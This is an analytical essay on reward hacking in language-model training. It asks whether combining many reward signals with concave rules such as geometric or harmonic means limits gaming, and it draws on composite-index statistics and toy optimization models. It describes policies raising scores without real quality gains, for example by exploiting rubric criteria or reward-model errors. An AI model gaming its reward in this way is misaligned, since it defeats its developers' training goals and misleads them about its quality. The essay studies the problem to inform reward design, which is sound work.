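# Does concave aggregation of many reward signals make gaming self-limiting?

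## Reward signals, composite scores and gaming

Developers train AI language models partly by scoring the models' responses and adjusting the models so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A reward signal is any number they use as a score, such as a prediction of how much people would like the response, the result of a software test, or a check on length. Training needs a single number per response, so developers who have several signals must combine them, usually with a weighted sum. Each signal is an imperfect measure of what developers want, so it can go up while the responses get no better.

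One idea for containing gaming is to combine the reward signals with diminishing returns, so that each further gain on a signal adds less to the total. Once training had pushed a signal high, pushing it further would earn little, so gaming would be self-limiting. Judging this idea requires a rough understanding of how the training works. Some knowledge of composite indices, such as country rankings, also helps, because statisticians were combining imperfect measures into one number long before anyone did so to train language models.

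### How training on human preferences works

The best-known reward signal comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT. They started with a model already trained to imitate responses written by hired contractors, then applied three further steps.

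1. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.
3. The first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

The model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The method worked well enough to become standard. The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

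The scores in step 2 have an arbitrary zero point, which is awkward for any rule that treats high scores differently from low ones. Under the usual statistical model, the probability that a person prefers response $y_2$ to response $y_1$ is $\sigma(r(y_2) - r(y_1))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore fits the data equally well.

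Step 3 normally includes a brake. The algorithm maximizes

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the brake. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, one samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become since the start. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the policy often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever have written. Most RLHF systems still use this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he keeps up to date.

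Lambert also shows that if this procedure ran to completion, the final probability of each response would be proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is its reward. Every extra $2.3\lambda$ of reward makes a response ten times more likely relative to the others. A response that the starting model almost never produced can therefore come to dominate if its reward is high enough and $\lambda$ is small enough.

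Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize against a score and needs no further training of the policy. It draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers like it for experiments because optimization pressure is easy to control through n. The KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 4.5 for n = 256.

### Why there are several signals

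OpenAI already had three aims for InstructGPT, that it be helpful, honest and harmless. Since then, the number of reward signals has grown too. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the current practice. In mathematics, a program checks whether the answer is correct and a second signal scores format, length or style. In programming, tests check that the code works and another signal rewards speed. Developers add these signals because no single one captures everything they want.

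For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer, developers often write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric. Another language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, $\sum_k w_k s_k / \sum_k w_k$, where $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric with twenty criteria in effect combines twenty reward signals into a weighted average.

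### Gaming

Gaming means raising a score without the improvement that the score should reflect. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimization. The score keeps rising while true quality, meaning what the designers want, stays flat or falls. Lambert distinguishes gaming from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones. A policy that games its reward does score better on new examples, but the score measures true quality imperfectly.

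*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model produces one of three outputs, the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores on a spurious signal are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward is a weighted sum, with 60% of the weight on true acceptability and 40% on the spurious score, so the outputs get rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The better of the two common outputs gets the higher reward, so the reward looks informative on ordinary samples. But the rare output, which is the worst, gets the highest reward of all. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the following averages.

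| n | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting from a few draws helps because it mostly weeds out the second output, but selecting from a hundred hurts because the third output will probably appear at least once, and it is always selected when it does.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller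 models. The smaller models' scores kept rising during optimization, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

The curves were regular enough to fit with short formulas. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and under reinforcement learning it follows $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at the outset and $\beta$ how fast the improvement gives way to damage. In the best-of-n formula the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on that formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more preference data also helped. The KL penalty did less than one might hope.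 It stopped the policy from travelling as far, much as ending the training early would have done, but the gold score at any given distance was no better. They warn that this last result may be sensitive to the training settings.

According to Gao and colleagues, the gold score falls, rather than just levelling off, mainly because optimization moves the responses away from the kind the reward model was trained on. Patterns that held in the training data then stop holding. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If the reward model's errors were instead well-behaved random noise, independent of quality, choosing high scorers would waste some of the selection on lucky noise, but quality would still go up.

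The gold model was itself a reward model, built on the same architecture as the ones under test, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labelers mark as better and what people want. Not every imperfect score produces a peak and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response, which does no harm because it still ranks the responses correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favor particular behaviors that optimization can find.

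Sometimes quality stops improving but doesn't collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with a KL penalty and compared gains in the training score and a gold score, measured in the same units. Between 41% and 66% of the training gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score, which levelled off. They attribute the lack of a collapse to the KL penalty, and with a looser penalty the gold score fell somewhat further from its peak.

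*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical rubrics. The training judge's score on a separate benchmark rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. The reward was already a weighted average of many criteria, so averaging alone is evidently not enough to prevent gaming, at least when one judge scores every criterion.

### Composite indices

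A composite index combines several indicators into one number, usually to compare countries, universities or hospitals on something no single indicator captures, such as competitiveness or sustainability. The standard manual, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), uses the Technology Achievement Index as its running example. This United Nations index combines eight indicators, including patents per person, years of schooling and access to telephones.

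Once the builders of a composite index have chosen their indicators, they put them on a common scale, because values in different units, such as patents and years, cannot be added. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* describes the common method, min-max, which subtracts the lowest value any country has, divides by the difference between the highest and lowest values, and expresses the result on a scale from 0 to 100. The builders then give each indicator a weight and combine the weighted values. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common way to combine them is the arithmetic mean.

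A combined reward has the same mathematical form as a composite index. In both, an aggregation rule, a function $f$, turns K numbers into one, whether those numbers are a country's indicator values or a response's scores. Developers also go through the same steps as index builders. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system for writing case reports on rare diseases, has a reward with six components, each confined to the range from 0 to 1. Four of them, which assess such things as finding the right sources and covering the facts about the patient, have a weight of 0.20 each. The two that check formatting have a weight of 0.10 each, so that good formatting cannot outweigh clinical content. Its developers then repeated the training with three other sets of weights to see how much the choice mattered, a kind of sensitivity test that the OECD handbook recommends to index builders.

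Composite indices and combined rewards also share weaknesses. The handbook warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in some dimensions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an equivalent problem in rubric training, where a response that misses a critical criterion can regain the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Index builders call this property compensability. Any result proved from the shape of $f$ alone holds for both country rankings and rewards.

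Language models in training respond to composite scores differently from universities. A university that wants to climb a ranking has to spend money and staff time, and it can choose where to spend them. If another point on one indicator is worth almost nothing, it has a reason to spend elsewhere. A policy in training has no budget and does not plan this way. The algorithm samples responses and reinforces those that score better than the others, whatever the reason. Yang and colleagues describe how this affects an easy trick such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Once some responses contain the trick and score well, every later training step strengthens it, and if many rubrics share the same criterion, training strengthens it on all those prompts at once. The KL penalty is the closest equivalent to a budget constraint, but it penalizes responses that the starting model was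 unlikely to produce, which are not necessarily difficult ones. An argument about where a rational institution would put its effort therefore needs some adaptation before it applies to a language model.

### The question

Index builders have long used aggregation rules with diminishing returns, which are called concave. For example, the Technology Achievement Index uses the logarithms of its telephone and electricity figures, so each further increase adds less to a country's score. A developer could also use a concave rule to aggregate reward signals.

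Combining imperfect signals with a concave rule cannot make gaming impossible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward unhackable if raising it can never lower true quality. They proved that, across all possible policies, a reward that ranks policies even slightly differently from true quality is unhackable only if either the reward or true quality is the same for every policy. A concave rule might still reduce, delay or cap the damage from gaming.

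A fair test changes only the function that combines the scores. It keeps the reward signals, the starting model and the amount of optimization the same, because better signals or less optimization would help under any rule. The question is whether the shape of the combining function limits how far the combined score can rise without a matching rise in true quality.

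## Compensatory, concave and non-compensatory rules

Suppose three reward signals, each running from 0 to 1, score two responses. One response gets (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and the other gets (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Both average 0.6, so a developer who averages the signals treats the responses as equally good, although the first has nearly failed on one signal. Whether they should count as equal depends on how far a high score should make up for a low one, and aggregation rules differ on this. Even a rule with diminishing returns can let a high enough score on one signal make up for almost any failure on another.

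### The power means

Most of the rules that matter here belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $x_i$ are the n scores, which must be positive, and p is a number the developer chooses. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Lowering p never raises the total, and leaves it unchanged if all the scores are equal.

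To find how a rule trades one signal for another, take a small amount away from signal i and ask how much signal j must gain to restore the total. The total responds to a small change in $x_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n}\, x_i^{\,p-1} M_p^{\,1-p}.$$

Dividing this by the same expression for signal j cancels the common factors and leaves the trade-off rate, $(x_i/x_j)^{p-1}$. This rate is always 1 for the arithmetic mean. For any p below 1, a small gain on a high score raises the aggregate less than the same gain on a low score. In the profile (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), the first score is nine times the second, which gives the rates in the last column.

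| Rule | p | (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Worth of a small gain on the first signal, relative to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | → 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1/9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1/81 |
| Minimum | → −∞ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |

Economists describe the same thing with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace another. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, give it as 1/(1 − p). It is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean, one half for the harmonic mean and zero for the minimum.

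A rule is concave if a profile halfway between two others always scores at least the average of their scores, and convex if it always scores at most that average. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) states that power means are concave for p ≤ 1 and convex for p ≥ 1. The arithmetic mean (p = 1) is both. Concave power means therefore range from the plain average, which has no diminishing returns, to the minimum, so knowing only that a rule is concave tells you very little about how an inflated score can affect the result.

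The diminishing returns also apply only to a score that rises faster than the others. If every score doubles, the power mean doubles too, for any p. A trick that raised all the signals in proportion would therefore have no diminishing returns under any of these rules.

*Composite Indices Construction* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2020) classifies aggregation rules by how much compensation they allow: the arithmetic mean is compensatory, the geometric and harmonic means are partially compensatory, and the minimum is non-compensatory. Other papers use these terms more loosely. For example, *A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2024) recommends the geometric mean partly on the ground that it is "non-compensative". Strictly, a rule is non-compensatory only if no gain on one signal can make up for a loss on another, and the geometric mean does not meet that definition.

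### How much an inflated score can buy

Under the geometric mean, doubling one score offsets halving another, however high the first score is. The product can grow without limit, so inflating a single score can raise the total to any level, as long as no other score is zero. The response with scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) would match the balanced response's total if its first score rose to 2.7.

Raising the geometric mean through one score alone does get harder as signals are added. Doubling it requires multiplying that score by $2^n$, which is 8 for three signals and about a million for twenty. How much this protects against gaming depends on how high the score can go. If the scale stops at 1, the response with a 0.1 can reach at most 0.46, even with perfect marks on the other two signals, so it can never catch up. That limit comes from the scale's maximum as much as from the rule.

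If scores have no upper limit, the sign of p determines whether the mean can grow without limit when only one score rises. When p is positive and one score goes to infinity, its term $x^p$ also goes to infinity, and so does the mean. When p is negative, that term shrinks to zero and the mean approaches a finite value set by the other scores. The geometric mean, at p = 0, also grows without limit. Here are the totals for two signals, with one score fixed at 0.5 while the other increases.

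| Runaway score | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 2.24 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50.25 | 7.07 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The signals that stay uninflated set a ceiling on the harmonic mean, and that ceiling rises as more signals are inflated. With twenty signals at 0.5, raising one to infinity lifts the harmonic mean to only 0.53, but raising nineteen lifts it to 10. The minimum stays at 0.5 until all twenty are inflated, but it rewards only improvements to the lowest score, so (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) tie.

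Saturating transformations are another way to impose a ceiling. A developer could replace each score x with x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 without reaching it, and average the results. If there are two signals and one scores 0.5, the average cannot exceed 0.67. Square roots and logarithms also have diminishing returns but no ceiling, while the log-sigmoid, which some developers apply to reward-model scores, does have a ceiling.

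When one of two signals has a very low score, inflating the other adds almost nothing to their harmonic mean. But in an average of saturated scores, the inflated signal can still contribute its full half of the maximum total, even if the other signal is zero.

All of this depends on where zero is, which is arbitrary for reward-model scores. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change how the arithmetic mean ranks responses, but it shrinks the gap between the two example profiles' geometric means from 0.18 to 0.04, and larger constants shrink it towards zero. The geometric mean is also undefined for scores below zero. The OECD handbook matches geometric aggregation to strictly positive data on ratio scales, such as weights in kilograms, where zero means none.

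### Three kinds of curvature

A proposal to give rewards "diminishing returns" could mean at least three things. Decancq and Lugo work with a general index that helps to separate two of them. Each score first goes through a transformation of its own, $g_i$, and a weighted power mean then combines the transformed scores. The trade-off rate between signals i and j becomes

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j}\cdot\frac{g_i'(x_i)}{g_j'(x_j)}\cdot\left(\frac{g_j(x_j)}{g_i(x_i)}\right)^{1-p},$$

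where $w_i$ is the weight of signal i and $g_i'$ is the slope of its transformation. The middle factor comes from bending each signal separately, and the last comes from the way the index combines them.

With *diminishing returns within each signal*, the transformations are concave and p stays at 1, so the total is a sum such as $\sum_i w_i \log x_i$. Each extra point on a signal adds less than the one before, but the amount it adds doesn't depend on the other signals. An extra point for correctness adds as much to the total for a polite answer as for an equally correct rude one.

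*Complementarity between signals* means that the value of a gain on one signal depends on the level of the others. The minimum and the product are both extreme cases. If a developer multiplies a correctness score by a safety score, raising correctness adds nothing when safety is zero. Complementarity does not require diminishing returns. With safety held fixed, doubling correctness doubles the product. The product is also not concave, since (0, 0) scores 0, (1, 1) scores 1 and their midpoint scores only 0.25.

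*A concave function of the total* adds the scores first and then transforms the sum, for example by taking its square root. This leaves every trade-off rate unchanged, because the slope of the outer function cancels. The two example profiles still tie, and best-of-n sampling picks the same response as it would with the plain sum. The sizes of the gaps between rewards do change, which matters in reinforcement learning because the algorithm maximizes an average. A policy that alternates between totals of 0 and 1 has the same average total as one that always gets 0.5. After a square root, the alternating policy averages 0.5 and the steady one 0.71.

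The categories overlap. The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank single responses in the same order, but the choice between them matters when the sizes of the rewards count. For example, when the first of two signals rises from 0.25 to 1, the sum of logarithms increases by log 4 whatever the value of the second, while the geometric mean increases by 0.25 if the second signal is at 0.25 and by 0.5 if it is at 1.

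Pass/fail signals, such as software tests and many rubric criteria, take only the values 0 and 1, and on two points every curve is a straight line:

$$g(x) = g(0) + \big(g(1) - g(0)\big)\,x.$$

Applying a concave function to a single pass/fail signal only changes its weight. If a developer takes the logarithm of one plus each test result to get diminishing returns, the reward is still a weighted sum of the results. The important quantity is the credit for a single success, which is f(1,0) − f(0,0) in the two-signal analysis by Li and colleagues. The table shows this credit as a share of the reward for passing both signals.

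| Rule for two pass/fail signals | Credit for passing only one |
|---|---|
| Average, with or without the same transformation of each signal | 0.50 |
| Square root of the average | 0.71 |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean, harmonic mean or minimum | 0 |

Taking a concave function of the total therefore weakens the incentive to pursue the hard signal once a policy has collected the easy one, because the first success earns most of the reward and the second adds little. Complementarity strengthens that incentive, but in its strongest forms it gives a policy that cannot yet pass both signals nothing to learn from.

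Curvature also does not distinguish one signal from another. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal weights give the profiles (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) the same reward, even if one is a correct answer in the wrong format and the other a wrong answer in the right format. Every rule in the table above would tie them, because each treats the signals alike.

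### A penalty for imbalance

Another approach keeps the arithmetic mean and subtracts something for unevenness. The Mazziotta–Pareto index, which Italy's national statistical office uses, is

$$M\left(1 - \frac{S^2}{M^2}\right),$$

where M is the arithmetic mean of a profile's scores and $S^2$ is their variance. The balanced profile (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) has no variance and keeps its 0.60. The profile (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) has a variance of 0.127 and drops to 0.39, a little below its geometric mean.

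With two signals, the formula reduces to the harmonic mean. With three or more, the index can fall when one score rises, which no power mean can do. For example, if two scores stay at 0.2 while the third rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the index climbs from 0.20 to about 0.23 when the third score reaches 0.45, then falls to 0.16. Mariani and colleagues prove only that the index is "weakly monotone", meaning that it cannot fall when all the scores rise by the same amount.

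This formula has some appeal for containing gaming, since a runaway score would eventually reduce the policy's reward. But it treats a real improvement the same way as a runaway score. A response that became much more accurate while staying equally brief and polite could lose reward as a result. A policy could also respond to the penalty by lowering its best score, which is an odd thing to train for.

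### What weights mean

So far "non-compensatory" has meant the minimum, where only the lowest score counts. Statisticians who build indices also use the word in a stricter sense, which comes from an argument about weights. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) starts from the common practice of giving larger weights to more important indicators. It then derives the trade-off rate between indicators j and r in a weighted sum, which is $w_j/w_r$. The weights therefore set trade-off rates, even if the person who chose them meant them to express importance, and those rates depend on the indicators' units.

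Their example is an index that includes GDP and the percentage of species under protection. Suppose one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP. If the builders switch to GDP per head, the same judgement might become 100 euros per head, and the ratio of the two weights must fall from 100 million to 100. Rescaling the data doesn't remove the problem. As a share of the highest value in the example, the GDP equivalent of one percentage point is 0.001 when measured in total and about 0.003 when measured per head, so the weights must still differ.

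The same holds for rewards. If two signals have equal weights and a developer rescales one to twice its range, its influence on the policy doubles, though no one has decided that it is twice as important. Munda and Nardo accept only one way of setting weights for a sum, which is to ask directly about trade-offs. The builder finds pairs of cases that differ on two indicators but seem equally good overall, then solves for the weights that make each pair tie. This takes N − 1 such judgements for N indicators, and Munda and Nardo concede that it is very hard in practice.

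They argue that weights can only measure importance if the rule uses the order of the scores and ignores the size of the differences between them. This leads to methods named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century voting theorist, which treat indicators as voters and countries as candidates. For each pair of countries, these methods add up the weights of the indicators on which the first country does better, plus half the weight of any ties. In the OECD handbook's example, Finland beats the United States on four of eight equally weighted indicators and so gets 0.5. The handbook's method then selects the complete ranking with the most support, summed over all the pairs.

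An inflated score gains very little under such a rule. If the other responses all score 0.6, a score of 9,000 wins the same comparisons as a score of 0.9. But the size of a failure doesn't count either. A response with scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) beats one with (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) because it is ahead on two of the three signals. The same unbalanced response ties under the arithmetic mean and loses under every power mean with p below 1, yet it wins under the rule that index builders regard as properly non-compensatory. A developer who wants to protect a signal from neglect would be wrong to choose a rule only because it is called non-compensatory.

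Pairwise methods can also produce majorities that form a cycle. In an example from Condorcet with 60 indicators, 33 favor country a over b, 42 favor b over c, and 35 favor c over a. Choosing the ranking with the most total support gives the order b, c, a, but it requires checking every possible ranking, and there are 120 for five countries and more than 3.6 million for ten. The handbook also warns against giving any indicator more than half the weight, since that indicator would then decide every comparison alone. In a reward, giving correctness that much weight might be a useful way to put it first. Pairwise methods are also harder to use in training, because they only rank the responses they compare, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each response.

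### Choosing a rule

In the OECD handbook, the choice of rule depends on how far the builders of an index will let one indicator substitute for another. The handbook considers a weighted sum suitable when the indicators share a unit of measurement and the builders accept that a surplus on one can offset a deficit on another. A sum also assumes that the indicators do not interact. The handbook questions this assumption for ecosystems, where several pollutants together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. It recommends the geometric mean, which it calls an "in-between solution", to builders who want some limit on compensation. If they hold that economic growth cannot make up for a loss of social cohesion at all, the handbook considers both methods unsuitable and recommends the pairwise methods.

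The choice of rule can change rankings substantially. With equal weights on the Technology Achievement Index, South Korea comes 5th of 23 countries under a weighted sum, 9th under the pairwise method and 16th under the geometric mean. Its figure for Internet use was 4.8, against 200.2 for Finland, and a value that small greatly lowers a geometric mean. Belgium comes 14th under the sum, 17th under the pairwise method and 9th under the geometric mean.

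Mazziotta and Pareto suggest reporting the range from the minimum to the arithmetic mean. In their data on well-being in Italian regions, Valle d'Aosta has a slightly higher average than Liguria (101.2 against 100.6) but a lower minimum (89.4 against 92.4), so their order depends on the rule. Calabria's minimum is above Sicily's average, so Calabria ranks higher under every power mean with p up to 1. A developer could run the same check on pairs of responses to see how often the choice of rule would change their order.

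Index builders can also mix aggregation rules. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019), in *Step 6*, a set of European Commission training slides, give the example of the European Skills Index, which takes arithmetic means within each dimension and a geometric mean across dimensions. A high score on one indicator can then fully offset a low score on another in the same dimension, but a high score in one dimension can only partly offset a low score in another. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna also advise against averaging indicators whose correlations fall outside a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. This advice is hard to apply to reward design, because signals that were correlated before training may stop being correlated once a policy starts to exploit one of them.

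The handbook's remarks on incentives come closest to the idea that gaming limits itself. It compares a country with scores (21, 1, 1, 1) and one with (6, 6, 6, 6). Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If each country raises its second indicator by one unit, the first country's geometric mean rises by 19% and the second's by 4%. The handbook concludes that countries have more reason to work on their weak areas under the geometric mean than under a weighted sum.

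Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna make the same point about choices within one country. Their example country scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. Adding one point to any of these scores raises the arithmetic mean by about 5%. The geometric mean rises by about 20% if the point is added to sanitation and by about 4% if it is added to water. Moving a point from sanitation to water leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged and cuts the geometric mean by almost a third.

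These calculations compare equal gains, which may not be equally hard to achieve. For the country at (21, 1, 1, 1), one more unit on the high indicator raises the geometric mean by about 1.2%, roughly a sixteenth of the increase from one more unit on a low indicator. Raising the high indicator is still the better use of effort if it is more than about sixteen times as easy.

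## The argument that gaming limits itself, premise by premise

The OECD handbook's example explains why a country would attend to its weakest indicator under a geometric mean, but not how the country would raise it. Real improvement and gaming can produce the same score, and a formula whose only inputs are scores credits them equally. Diminishing returns alone therefore cannot establish that gaming limits itself, at least in the sense developers would care about.

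### Three meanings of "self-limiting"

The claim might mean only that the gain from gaming one signal shrinks as its score rises. This is true if the aggregation rule is strictly concave and the other signals don't change. Under a sum of logarithms, inflating a score from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the total, while inflating it from 100 to 101 adds 0.01.

However, training can reinforce a trick just as strongly when it gains less reward. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Li and colleagues analyze, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group use a trick, and nothing else affects their rewards. After the division, the responses with the trick get +1 and the others get −1, whether the trick added 0.69 or 0.01. Some versions of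 GRPO leave out the division, so they reinforce the trick less when it gains less.

The claim might instead mean that total gaming is bounded, but a saturating transformation bounds only the reward that gaming can earn. Each further step of gaming still earns something, and the damage can keep growing after the reward has almost stopped increasing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, noted that capping the reward can rule out strategies with extreme payoffs but cannot stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The robot needs only the ordinary reward for a clean room, which is below any sensible cap.

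Finally, the claim might mean that effort moves from gaming to real improvement. Developers would most like this reading to be true, but it requires the most assumptions.

### What the argument assumes

For effort to move to real improvement, four premises have to hold.

1. The scales are comparable. A concave rule directs effort towards low scores, so a low score on one signal has to mean roughly what it means on another.
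2. The signals cover what matters. Otherwise the optimizer can raise a neglected signal at the expense of some quality that no signal measures.
3. The signals do not share errors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested combining several rewards by averaging them or taking the minimum or a quantile, but warned that some bad behaviors might affect all of them together. If one trick raises every score, no signal lags behind.
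4. Raising a lagging signal honestly is cheaper than faking it.

Diminishing returns don't make any of these premises true. The fourth is easy to overlook because "improving the weakest score" sounds like honest work.

### A model with two signals

The outcome depends heavily on how much effort it takes to raise each signal, as a small model shows. Two signals start at 1, and an optimizer has 12 units of effort to use on raising them. Each further point on a signal takes a fixed amount of effort.

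| | Honest improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 2 per point | 1 per point |
| Signal 2 | 4 per point | 8 per point |

If the reward is the plain sum of the signals, gaming signal 1 always earns the most reward per unit of budget, so the whole budget goes to gaming that signal.

With a sum of logarithms, suppose the optimizer spends $a$ on gaming signal 1 and $b$ on improving signal 2. The reward is

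$$\log(1 + a) + \log(1 + b/4).$$

One more unit of budget adds $1/(1+a)$ if it goes to signal 1 and $1/(4+b)$ if it goes to signal 2. These gains start at 1 and ¼, so the optimizer puts its first three units into gaming, after which the gains are equal. It then keeps them equal by splitting the remaining nine units evenly between gaming and improvement, for totals of 7.5 units of gaming and 4.5 of improvement.

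The same calculation for other rules gives these results.

| Rule | Spent on gaming signal 1 | Spent on improving signal 2 | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 13 and 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 12 | 0 | 13 and 1 |
| Sum of logarithms | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 and 2.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 4.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 and 2.8 |
| Minimum | 2.4 | 9.6 | 3.4 and 3.4 |

Square roots have diminishing returns, but they don't change the result here, because improving signal 2 becomes worthwhile only once signal 1 reaches 16, which would take a budget of more than 15. Logarithms don't limit gaming either, since half of any extra budget would still go to gaming signal 1. Even if the signals were aggregated by taking their minimum, a fifth of any extra budget would go to gaming signal 1.

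If gaming signal 2 takes 1 unit of budget per point instead of 8, the optimizer spends only on gaming under every rule in the table. Every way of splitting the budget between faking the two signals gives the same plain sum, while under the three most curved rules the optimizer spends 6 on faking each signal. Both signals then finish at 7. This profile is more balanced than most in the table and has a higher minimum than any of them, but none of the gain comes from real improvement.

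In this model, the curvature of the rule determines which signal the optimizer raises, but whether it does so by gaming or by honest improvement depends on the relative effort each takes. Gaming signal 1 takes half as much effort as honestly improving it, so no rule in the table leads to any honest improvement in that signal.

The result also depends on how the signals are scaled. If 10 is added to both scores before taking logarithms, the optimizer goes back to spending its whole budget on gaming signal 1, because neither score is low any more. This matters for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. Taking the minimum is instead sensitive to the units of each signal. If signal 2 is measured on a scale ten times as large, so that it starts at 10, the optimizer spends 11.1 of its 12 units of budget on gaming signal 1 to bring it level with signal 2.

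### When honest effort can win

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies a general version of this problem. An agent divides a budget of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more scores. The evaluator sees the scores but not the actions. The evaluator can use any rule in which, roughly, higher scores never hurt the agent and raising at least one of them always helps.

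They prove that if some mix of other actions can match an action's effect on every score with less effort, the agent will never choose that action under any such rule. This holds for any budget and however quickly the returns to effort diminish. They also prove that if one of these rules can make a pattern of effort optimal, so can a weighted sum with suitable weights.

The second result makes concave rules look much less special. In the two-signal model, a plain sum that gives signal 2 a weight of 5 would send all 12 units into honest improvement, more than even the minimum achieves. But the developer would have to know how many units it takes to raise each signal, because all 12 go to gaming at a weight of 3.9 and none do at 4.1. A concave rule produces a mixture of gaming and honest improvement over a wide range of these requirements, which helps a developer who has to guess them.

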